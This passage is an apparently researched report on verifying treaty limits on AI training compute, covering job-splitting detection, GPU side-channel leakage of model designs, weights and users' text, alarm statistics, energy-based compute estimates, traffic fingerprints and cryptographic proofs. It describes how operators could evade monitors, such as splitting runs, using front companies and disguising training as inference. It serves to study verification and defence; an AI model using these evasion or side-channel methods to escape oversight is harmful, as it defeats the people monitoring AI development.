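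They argue that providers could detect all three by pooling their records. This assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that all report large jobs to a central body. Each provider checks jobs against thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as "training", and a job above one or two as "potentially training". The central body then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, whether they run one after another or in parallel while exchanging a lot of data.

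The threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal limit. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for a limit of 10^26. If a customer split a run of 2 × 10^26 operations into 50 equal jobs at five providers, each job would use 4 × 10^24. That is far below the legal limit but above the threshold, so every provider would report its share and the reports would reveal the total. Smaller jobs could stay below the threshold for total operations, but they would still exceed the speed threshold. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, the threshold would be about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier.

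A busy chatbot service would exceed that speed too. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few customers at this scale and think inspectors could look into each one. They also argue that disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth that training needs. That is true of total computing, but synchronizing rarely reduces the bandwidth needed, and a patient customer can train at a lower speed. If size alone triggers the alarm, inspectors still have to determine which large jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari make the same point, saying that the defense against splitting fails if customers can disguise training from the provider that hosts it.

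Seferis and Fist say their method can fail when parallel jobs hardly communicate. They thought frontier models were unlikely to be trained this way, partly because the experiments they knew of had trained models with at most 1 billion weights, but Covenant-72B is more than 70 times that size.

The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. A developer could use front companies to make one run look like the work of several unrelated small customers. Parallel jobs might still be detected because they exchange data, but consecutive jobs need only one copy of the weights at each handover, which could pass for an ordinary backup. The assumption that a developer would wait at most 18 months is also questionable, since Rahman's estimate for a world under a strict treaty is two years. A large provider in a country outside the arrangement could also host part of the run without reporting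 it, so the reported total would be too low.

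## What the readings reveal about models and users

An operator who accepts monitoring also has to consider what else the verifier might learn. Rahman and Tajdari call NVML telemetry "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the counters record physical effects, such as power and temperature, without giving access to weights or training data. But someone might still infer secrets from the readings. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from physical effects, and Rahman and Tajdari's survey of related work includes a study that recovered the design of neural networks from a power cable.

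The claim holds up fairly well for NVML counters read once a second, though even these could reveal a lot about an operator's plans. It is much weaker for fast probes.

### Why layers leave different traces

A GPU runs a model as a series of steps, such as a matrix multiplication followed by a simpler operation on the result. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that each step normally has to finish before the next can start. The GPU's cores briefly go idle between steps, causing a sharp drop in current that marks where one step ends and the next begins.

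Between the drops, the signal's strength depends on the kind of operation, and its duration depends largely on the size of the layer. A layer with twice as many inputs and outputs as another has four times as many weights, so its matrix multiplication takes about four times as long. Someone who has recorded many known networks can therefore infer the design of an unknown one from the pattern of its signal.

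Maia and colleagues found that the signal changed with the size of the input but not with its content. At a much finer scale, the values being processed do affect the signal, because they change how much energy each operation uses. Attempts to steal weights rely on these differences.

### Recovering a model's design

Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. They trained their software on recordings of 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. It matched 96.8% of the signal to the right kind of operation, and for 40 of the 64 networks it recovered the whole sequence of steps exactly. It estimated the settings of convolutional layers, which are common in image models, with 96 to 97% accuracy.

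Maia and colleagues also rebuilt seven well-known image networks from their recordings. The recordings supplied each network's design but not its weights, so the researchers had to train the rebuilt versions, which then performed about as well as the originals. The attacker also had to know the size of the input and own a similar GPU.

Later work removed the need to get inside the computer. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna and a radio receiver that together fit in a backpack. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock, emit radio waves whose strength varies with memory activity. From one meter away, on five models of consumer GPU, the system identified the type of layer for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. None of the 260 designs in the test had appeared in the data used to fit the system. On one of the GPUs,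 the two figures were about 87% and 82% at five meters. Accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 42% at seven meters, while a concrete wall had little effect.

The system did worse on unfamiliar hardware. When Xiao and colleagues fitted it to one generation of GPU and tested it on another, it identified layers correctly only 70.5% of the time. They recorded recognizable signals from Llama, Meta's language model, but did not reconstruct its design. They also note that a model spread over several GPUs would probably require several antennas. An outsider trying this on a data center would also have to separate one chip's signal from those of thousands of others, while a verifier with a probe on each chip's cable would not.

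Xiao and colleagues recorded 8 million antenna readings a second but reduced them to 10,000 a second before analysis. The table compares that rate with those of the instruments proposed for verification. It uses the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model reading a 2,000-token prompt on four H100s, where each of the 80 layers takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

| Instrument | Readings a second | Readings per layer |
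|---|---|---|
| NVML counters in Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 0.002 |
| Data-center counters at their fastest | 10 | 0.02 |
| Radio signal in Xiao and colleagues, after reduction | 10,000 | 22 |
| Current probe in Gargiulo and Kulp, lowest rate tested | 38,000 | 83 |
| Magnetic sensor in Maia and colleagues | 47,000 | 103 |
| Current probe in Kimpson | 200,000 | 440 |
| Current probe in Gargiulo and Kulp, full speed | 9.8 million | 21,000 |

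The chips make almost six complete passes through the model between NVML readings, so NVML can't separate the layers. Both current probes are fast enough to do so. Nobody appears to have tried to recover a model's design from the probes' recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings of 17 open models, so other researchers could easily check whether it can be done.

On-chip counters would also be unsafe if read at high speed. Xiao and colleagues did most of their fitting on records of memory activity that NVIDIA's profiling software took 10,000 times a second, because these followed much the same pattern as the radio signal. The low rate of NVML readings protects the design, and a verifier who asked for faster counters would gradually weaken that protection.

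A model's design is worth less than its weights, and developers of open models publish it. A closed model's design is a trade secret, and it can also help an attacker. Xiao and colleagues made images intended to fool a classifier, and the images succeeded about 20 percentage points more often when based on the classifier's recovered design than when based on a mixture of standard designs.

### Recovering weights

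Stealing weights is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe directly above the chip of a small GPU board made for robots and similar devices, and took 20 billion readings a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They needed at least 100,000 recordings on average, using inputs chosen to make the task easier.

Horvath and colleagues then tried a longer range, with an antenna 100 centimeters from a consumer GPU and a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running a Llama model with about a billion weights. In each of three matrices, they assumed they already knew seven weights and looked for an eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Guessing would have put it near 2,500th on average, so the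 signal contained information about the weights, but they say the long-range attack is not yet practical. Counting the tokens the model generated was much easier, because each token left a visible pulse.

Horvath and two members of that team also contributed to a more skeptical study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss et al., 2026), which simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free readings. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method, but 5,000 to make a working copy of an 8-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, even the first layer required more than ten million recordings.

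Rounding is one reason. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 8 are 1/128 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8. An attacker who can detect only the running total can't tell which one the chip added. A network's data also becomes less varied in deeper layers, which gives the attacker fewer differences to work with.

A verifier's current probe is also poorly suited to extracting weights. Little of its signal is above 20 kilohertz, and an H100 goes through about 100,000 clock cycles in one cycle of a 20-kilohertz signal, whereas the attacks in *Kraken* depended on changes over a few clock cycles. It therefore looks very unlikely that anyone could steal a frontier model's weights through the power cable with current methods. The most exposed weights are probably those that LoRA adds to a public model, because an attacker would need only that small set, as Horvath and colleagues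 point out.

NVML readings contain far less information. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that a 70-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take over three years to leave a building at 5 kilobits a second. Nine two-byte counters read once a second produce 0.14 kilobits a second, so one chip's readings would take more than a century to carry the model out, even if they contained nothing but weights. Readings from 10,000 chips would take less than five days on the same assumption. Ordinary readings would never come close to leaking weights this fast, but an intruder could try to smuggle data out by deliberately varying the chips' activity, which is a reason to restrict access to raw telemetry.

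### Recovering users' text

A dense model does nearly the same calculations for any two texts of the same length, but in a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how much text can be recovered from a model's choices of experts. Kulp also worked on the current-probe study. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers that picks 4 of 32 experts in each. Their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the chosen experts alone.

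The arithmetic shows why this is possible. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to

log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits

of information, and 24 layers can carry up to 363 bits. The real figure is lower because some choices are more common than others and the layers' choices are related. Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements reduce the upper limit to 206 bits per token. Picking one token out of the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18.

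They assumed that the attacker already had the list. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, obtained similar information from hardware, partly by reading a GPU's performance counters. They report success rates of 99.8% in inferring patients' private inputs in healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing a model's responses. Their attacker needed a program on the same machine, access to detailed counters and a lot of practice with the same model.

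The model's answers were more exposed than the prompts. The model generates an answer one token at a time, so the attacker can follow the choice of experts in order. When it reads a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, and the attacker sees only a total for each expert. Even those totals can suggest the prompt's subject. Ding and colleagues compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about hemophilia and found significantly different totals for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, the totals differed significantly for 85 experts.

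NVML readings taken once a second would almost certainly not expose users' text in this way. If a model produces a token every 10 milliseconds, one reading covers about 100 tokens of a single conversation, and a busy server handles dozens of conversations at once. NVML also has no counter for individual experts. Large models are a partial exception, because operators may put different experts on different chips. Each chip's readings would then roughly show how much all users together were using its experts. That might reveal a broad change of subject, but it would be very unlikely to reveal one person's question.

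A fast probe on every chip could show more. If a token passes through 24 layers in 10 milliseconds, it spends about 0.4 milliseconds in each, long enough for a probe taking 38,000 readings a second to record about 16 readings per layer. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that an attacker might only need to notice which GPU was active. On a busy chatbot service, most chips would be active in every layer, so it would be hard to tell which activity came from which user. A single analyst's text on an otherwise quiet government server would be more exposed. No experiment has tested either case with a verifier's probe.

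Detailed performance counters pose the most direct risk, because *MoEcho* has already demonstrated it. WAVE and *Penrose* both use such counters, so a verifier who adopted either one could not rely on the privacy argument that Rahman and Tajdari make for NVML.

### What slow counters could disclose

Slow counters reveal more about the operator than about the model or its users. The table lists what someone could probably infer from months of NVML readings.

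| Information | How it would appear | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a training run | Weeks of training, followed by a stop | Competitors and investors predicting a release |
| Size of a cluster | Number of chips that start and stop together | Competitors estimating a budget, states estimating a rival's capacity |
| Size of a model | Memory in use just after the weights load | Competitors estimating what the model costs to run |
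| Arrival of a new model | Chips across the fleet reloading their memory | Competitors planning their own launch |
| Customer demand | Daily rise and fall in power and utilization | Competitors and investors estimating revenue |

These facts reveal more in combination. If 10,000 H100s train for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If memory readings suggest that the new model has 70 billion weights, the rule of six operations per weight per token implies about 82 trillion tokens of training data, a figure few companies would want a competitor to know. The size estimate is the weakest part, because serving software often fills the remaining memory with cache soon after loading the weights.

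For a state, the timing of runs may be the most sensitive information in the readings. A rival could use it to learn how close a new military model was to completion and which data center mattered most at the time. Cluster size would be less sensitive under a treaty that already required states to declare it.

A verifier needs some of this information. Compute accounting measures the number of chips and the length of a run, so these details have to be protected by limiting what the verifier passes on.

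No published experiment appears to have measured what an outsider could learn about a model or its users from NVML readings taken once a second. The closest evidence comes from the MIT contest, where the best classifier could usually identify which of 26 types of network a chip was training. It used summary statistics that don't depend on rapid fluctuations, so it might keep much of its accuracy at a lower sampling rate. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 recordings would suit a direct test, because the two researchers know which model ran in each.

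*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an observer without special privileges who read an A100's power through NVML every 20 milliseconds while another user's model ran on part of the chip. That is 50 times as often as Rahman and Tajdari's monitor, though many of the readings were probably repeats because the A100 updates its power value less often. In a separate test, a customer confined to a small slice of the chip could read the power of the whole chip. Other users of a shared machine may therefore be collecting these readings as well as the verifier.

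Averaging gives some privacy protection. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that NVML's power figure, averaged over a second, can't resolve short periods of text generation or small batches. But NVML also has a counter of total energy used, and software can read it before and after a request to find out how much energy that request used. This counter is not among Rahman and Tajdari's nine, and a verifier concerned about privacy should probably leave it out.

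### Protections and what they cost

Sampling less often is the simplest protection. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well at 38,000 readings a second, but that is nearly four times the rate Xiao and colleagues used. A few hundred readings a second might be a better compromise, since the phases of training differed most below 200 hertz, but nobody has tested how well training or architectures could be detected at that rate. At one reading a second, the verifier would miss the brief dip during the optimizer update, which is the best evidence of diluted LoRA.

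Taking readings less often doesn't remove fast detail. Kimpson had no filter in front of the recorder, so fluctuations above about 100 kilohertz appeared in the recording as slower ones. These false fluctuations added at most 0.32% to the variance of the signal during training, but on an idle chip they could outweigh the genuine signal by up to 13 times. A privacy filter should therefore be an electronic component between the probe and the recorder, where software can't turn it off.

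Averaging readings over many chips hides what any one of them is doing if their workloads are unrelated. In a total for 64 such chips, the combined fluctuations of the other 63 are typically about eight times as large as that one chip's. This also makes it hard for the verifier to find a single chip that is secretly training, and after an alarm the verifier can't tell which chip to inspect. Averaging does little to keep a large training run private, because its chips do the same things at the same time.

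Classifying the readings on site protects much more. A device in the data center could release only a label for each half-minute window, one bit instead of about 4,300 from NVML. This would hide almost everything about the model's design and the users' text. The labels for each chip would still show when training runs began and ended, so an operator might ask for a single verdict per site per week.

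The drawback is that nobody outside can check the verdict. An accused operator would want to see the evidence, and so would any third country asked to support sanctions. The verifier also couldn't tell whether a device that raised no alarms was working. When Kimpson used the wrong reference recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work. Running known training as a test would expose that fault, but not the subtler one Kimpson caused by adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Both sides would need to keep those recordings and be able to examine them.

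Deleting raw data after classification limits the damage if someone later breaks into the verifier's systems. But it also prevents the verifier from searching old readings for signs of replay, or from applying a better classifier to them when researchers discover a new disguise. NVML readings take up only about 1.6 megabytes per chip per day, so storage is no reason to delete them. One compromise would be to keep the raw data on site for a few months, encrypted so that it can be opened only if both sides agree. The operator would still have to trust that no other copy exists, because nobody can prove that a file has been deleted everywhere.

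Some protections against outside spies would also hinder the verifier. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inference alongside the real model, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest extra computation that hides which experts are active. Either would give an operator a legitimate reason to run extra computation that could also disguise training. Metal shielding is a better choice for a monitored data center. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop long-range leakage, and it wouldn't affect a probe inside the shield.

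Letting operators inspect the verifier's sensors addresses the fear that these devices secretly record or transmit more than they should. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use poorly designed hardware mechanisms for surveillance, and they call for rules on who may see the information and how they may act on it. Under a treaty, the operator could receive 100 supposedly identical sensors, take apart 20 chosen at random, and install the rest. If 10 of the 100 had hidden transmitters, the operator would have about a 10% chance of missing them all. A simple sensor with a fixed filter would be easier to check than one with complicated software. But an operator who can study the whole device also learns what it fails to detect, and can use those gaps to disguise prohibited training.

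## From a "training" label to proof of a breach

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, 100 of which are secretly training a model. Rahman and Tajdari measured a 98.9% detection rate and a 3.06% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a single half-minute window would produce about 99 true alarms and 3,057 false ones, so only about one alarm in 32 would be real.

Kimpson's declared-work monitor seems to do much better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, but that rate would still produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. If each took ten minutes to check, the verifier would need about 1,900 people on duty at any moment. The rate is based on a single alarm, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across those chips.

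### Repeated alarms and shared errors

A verifier can remove many false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Each alarm changes the odds that a chip is training:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

In this fleet, the odds that a given chip is training start at about 1 to 1,000, and each alarm multiplies them by about 32. They are 1 to 31 after one alarm, roughly even after two, and 34 to 1 after three. Requiring three alarms in a row would flag about 97 of the 100 training chips and three of the other 99,900 within a minute and a half.

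But a classifier's errors tend to cluster, so later windows add less evidence than this calculation suggests. If 1% of the permitted chips run a job that the classifier always mistakes for training, the three-alarm rule flags about 1,000 permitted chips, and a 300-alarm rule would still flag nearly all of them.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If every pair of *n* windows has correlation ρ, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

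*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent windows. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth about ten independent ones, and even a year of monitoring would add almost nothing.

Comparing alarms across chips helps for a similar reason and has a similar limit. A hidden run on 100 chips should trigger alarms on all of them at once, while random errors would flag only about three of 100 permitted chips. But the chips in a permitted job also run the same program, so if the classifier misclassifies that program, it will probably flag the whole group.

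One advantage of shared errors is that the verifier can investigate them together. If 1,000 chips raise alarms because they all sort documents, one inspection might explain every alarm. The verifier could then add document sorting to the examples of permitted work, but this would give the operator a strong reason to make hidden training resemble document sorting.

### How much training took place

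Even a correct label says nothing about whether a run crossed a compute threshold. In 2026 a research fellow tried to fill this gap by estimating the number of operations in a training run from the energy its chips used:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation.

The fellow set the constants using training jobs with known operation counts, then tested the estimator on other jobs. The earlier experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, and the later one used two NVLink-connected V100s, which are older data-center GPUs.

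| Hardware | Readings used | Jobs | Typical error on new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | Power and memory activity | 21 | 4.5% (mean) |
| Two V100s | Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 88 | 15.1% (median) |
| Two V100s | Power only | 88 | 12.9% (median) |
| Two V100s | All three, combined by a small neural network | 88 | 10.4% (median) |

The formula did better with power alone than with all three readings. That is encouraging because a verifier can measure power with its own meter, although these experiments used the boards' built-in sensors. Errors on individual jobs were sometimes larger than the averages. Even on the Jetson, 59% of the random seven-job test groups included at least one job whose estimate was off by more than 10%.

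The fellow then designed training jobs to mislead the V100 estimator. The best strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7 × 10^24 operations would be estimated at 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A verifier could investigate every run with an estimate above 5.9 × 10^23, but many of those runs would be legal.

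A real operator would have more options than the fellow tested. The V100 jobs all used 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic on newer chips would probably make the estimate too low. Kimpson and colleagues' worst-case bound allows for this change, among others.

The verifier also has to decide which operations belong together. The fellow's program treated a job as finished once three checks, 1.5 seconds apart, found the chips almost idle. Any longer pause, such as a restart after a failure or a wait for rollouts, would split one run into two. The verifier can easily add up the pieces if it knows that they trained the same model. Three jobs of 4 × 10^23 operations each would break a limit of 10^24 if they trained one model in sequence but not if they trained three separate models, and the chips' power draw could be identical in both cases.

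### What the training was for

Some rules would permit training for certain purposes and forbid it for others. Suppose two companies start with the same open model of 70 billion weights. One trains it to fix bugs in the company's own accounting software. The other trains it as a general agent that can browse the web, run a business's email and carry out research projects. Both use RL, with 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens per update, and stop after 320 updates.

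The chips in both runs would alternate between generating text and updating weights. Both runs would use about the same amount of memory and send the same volume of new weights to the generating chips. Each would take about 10^21 operations, far below the draft treaty's cap of 10^23 on further training of existing models, so a rule based only on the number of operations would permit both.

Sandbox records might help tell the runs apart, since the general agent needs browsers and desktops as well as copies of software. But a company could train a fairly general agent mostly on programming tasks. The verifier would need the tasks and the scoring rules to distinguish the runs reliably. Even those might not be enough, because practice at fixing bugs could make a model better at other computer work, so the verifier would have to test the finished models on tasks outside their training.

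The same problem is clearer in safety training, where two runs can differ only in their scoring rule. A developer can teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons by rewarding refusals, and someone else could reward compliance on the same prompts.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies sort their own work by purpose. A company would log the chip-hours, code, datasets and owner of every research job, and AI systems and staff would then classify each job as "capabilities" work or not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also made them safer. The accounting tool would probably be a borderline case, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

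They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 6,000 of them. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 6,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about two days. An error of that size might be acceptable for a rule that limits capabilities work to, say, 20% of a company's computing, but not for one that bans individual runs.

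### Checking the operator's account

After an alarm, the verifier can ask what the chips were doing and then test the answer. Different methods of testing it can settle different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Whether the chips behaved as if they were training | Which model, what data, whether a rule allowed it |
| Traffic fingerprints | Whether the data the operator hands over is what crossed the cable at that time | What happened inside the cluster |
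| Rerunning samples | Whether the declared model and inputs produce the declared outputs | Work that the operator never declared |
| Cryptographic proofs | The same, without revealing the weights | Work that the operator never declared |

**Traffic fingerprints** prevent the operator from making up an explanation after the alarm. In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the verifier already holds timestamped hashes of everything that entered or left the cluster. The operator must keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. If the operator says the chips were answering customers' questions, it must produce questions and answers that match the hashes. A passive splitter on the cable gives the operator its own copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can check that only hashes leave the building.

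The design was a specification that nobody had built when it appeared in April 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave it to others to rerun the recorded work and decide whether it was legal. Preventing a secretly trained model from leaving the data center is also less useful if the operator can use it there.

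**Rerunning** tests whether the matching data is also true. A protected facility loads the declared weights, runs the recorded prompts and compares the answers with the recorded ones. A small sample can be enough. If 1% of a million recorded conversations are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false conversation. Rerunning can also expose RL disguised as customer service.

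An exact match requires the software to do its arithmetic in the same order each time, because a different order changes the rounding. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that software with this property is about 5% slower. Rerunning a training step requires far more saved data than rerunning a prompt. A prompt takes up kilobytes, but a step of full training on a 70-billion-weight model starts from about 1.1 terabytes of weights, gradients and optimizer averages, and the operator would have to save most of that for any step the verifier might choose.

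Both sides must also trust the facility. The verifier needs to know that the facility runs the programs it is supposed to run, and the operator needs to know that it will not leak prompts or weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests isolating the facility from all outside networks, repeating each calculation on several independently made machines, and releasing only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

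**Cryptographic proofs** could remove the need for that trust. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific model weights without revealing them. It later produces a proof that those weights generated a given output, which the verifier can check with far less computation than rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing else about the weights.

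These proofs have become much faster to produce, but they still take far longer than the work they check. *Sable* (2026) compares proof systems by the time they take per weight and token. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds on an A100. *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a faster GPU, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. FlashProve, which does produce zero-knowledge proofs, takes 0.56 on an H100 with 24 CPU cores. An H100 reading prompts at 40% of its peak speed needs about 0.005 picoseconds per weight and token, so FlashProve's proofs take roughly 110 times as long as the inference.

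Without a GPU, proving is impractical for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute on a CPU for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

Proving an inference takes 110 times as much computing as running it, but proving only a sample of conversations makes this more manageable. An operator who set aside computing equal to 0.1% of its inference could prove about one conversation in 110,000, ignoring the extra computing needed for long texts. The RL run in the earlier example has about 164,000 rollouts. If the operator passed them off as answers from a fixed model, the verifier would have a 77% chance of picking at least one, and the operator could not produce a valid proof for it. But shorter runs would often escape detection, and design mistakes in proof systems have sometimes let false statements pass.

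Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 15.7 seconds to prove a 512-token challenge for a model with 0.125 billion weights, and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. An H100 would train the larger model on that much text in about a tenth of a second. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the larger model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. A single update in a large pretraining run may use 4 million tokens, nearly 8,000 times as many as the challenge, so a verifier could only use these proofs to spot-check a run.

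With any of these methods, a mismatch alone does not prove cheating. A rerun might fail to reproduce a recorded answer because the operator lied, a memory chip flipped a bit, or the checking software has a bug. *A system overview* calls this the attribution problem. Operators have little reason to fear getting caught if they can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on steps in which the operator discloses more and more until both sides can tell an error from a deliberate breach.

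The strongest case would combine several kinds of evidence. For example, telemetry from a group of chips might look like training for three days, the operator might say that the chips were serving customers, and the recorded traffic might contain only a tenth of the text that such a service would produce. The operator would then have to explain what the rest of the computing was for. If the agreement requires operators to account for all their chip-hours, failing to do so could itself be a breach, and the verifier would not have to prove that training took place.

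### Verified inference first, or verified training too

These difficulties have led some researchers to propose a simpler rule, under which monitored chips may run only approved models with approved software. Any training would then be a violation, so its quantity and purpose would no longer matter. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this rule with "training verification", which checks that training stays within agreed limits. AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

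Speed is a large part of the case for inference first. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, which could reopen once there were better tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology in AI 2040 would take one to two years to prepare. That plan aims to give the United States confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at monitored sites, and to give China the same confidence about US chips.

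Inference-only verification also doesn't have to be perfect. If 1.5% of a country's chips are hidden, there are about 66 monitored chips for every hidden one. Once the checks make training on the monitored chips more than 66 times slower, the hidden chips become the larger threat, and stricter checks bring little benefit.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a few physical limits might work. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights disappear before the operator can copy them to other machines. Another is to recompute enough of the outputs to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of the traffic, which would make it hard to send rollouts elsewhere for training. The article estimates that either limit would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them,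 unless AI sped up the research.

Early results suggest that this is optimistic. In one test, wiping a rack of servers took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched. Compressing updates and sending them less often could also weaken limits on traffic. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day at one byte per weight. But Covenant-72B, the distributed run mentioned earlier, compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps. If the trillion-weight model were trained with the same methods and ten-second steps, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending data for every five minutes of training. Training would then be about ten times slower, rather than 66 times, though nobody knows whether the methods would work with thousands of racks.

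*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, 15 of which build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the opponent a treaty would have to plan for.

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, without dismissing it or asking researchers to turn straight to training. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, which matters because governments and companies may never agree to stop completely. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees with it. Lifland wants a pause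 in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If Amodei's view prevails, there will be no complete ban on training for inference-only tools to enforce.

A ban on all training would also stop developers from correcting a deployed model that turned out to be dangerous, unless the agreement made an exception. With an exception, the verifier would again have to judge a run's purpose, this time to decide whether it was a correction.

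Lifland's other proposal, audited reports of how companies use their computing, fits a slowdown better than a complete halt. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips depends on these reports, because a company could otherwise break almost any such limit on chips that nobody effectively monitors. The reports cover research, safety work and customer service, so they would be useful under either approach.

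The two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Both kinds of verification would use traffic records, protected facilities for rerunning work and a full count of the chips, so it makes sense to build these first. The sides disagree mainly over how much to spend now on what is needed only to verify permitted training, such as saved training states, cheaper proofs of training and a usable definition of allowed work. The definition may take the longest because engineers can't settle it alone. If work on it started only after inference verification succeeded, negotiators would not have a definition when they needed it.
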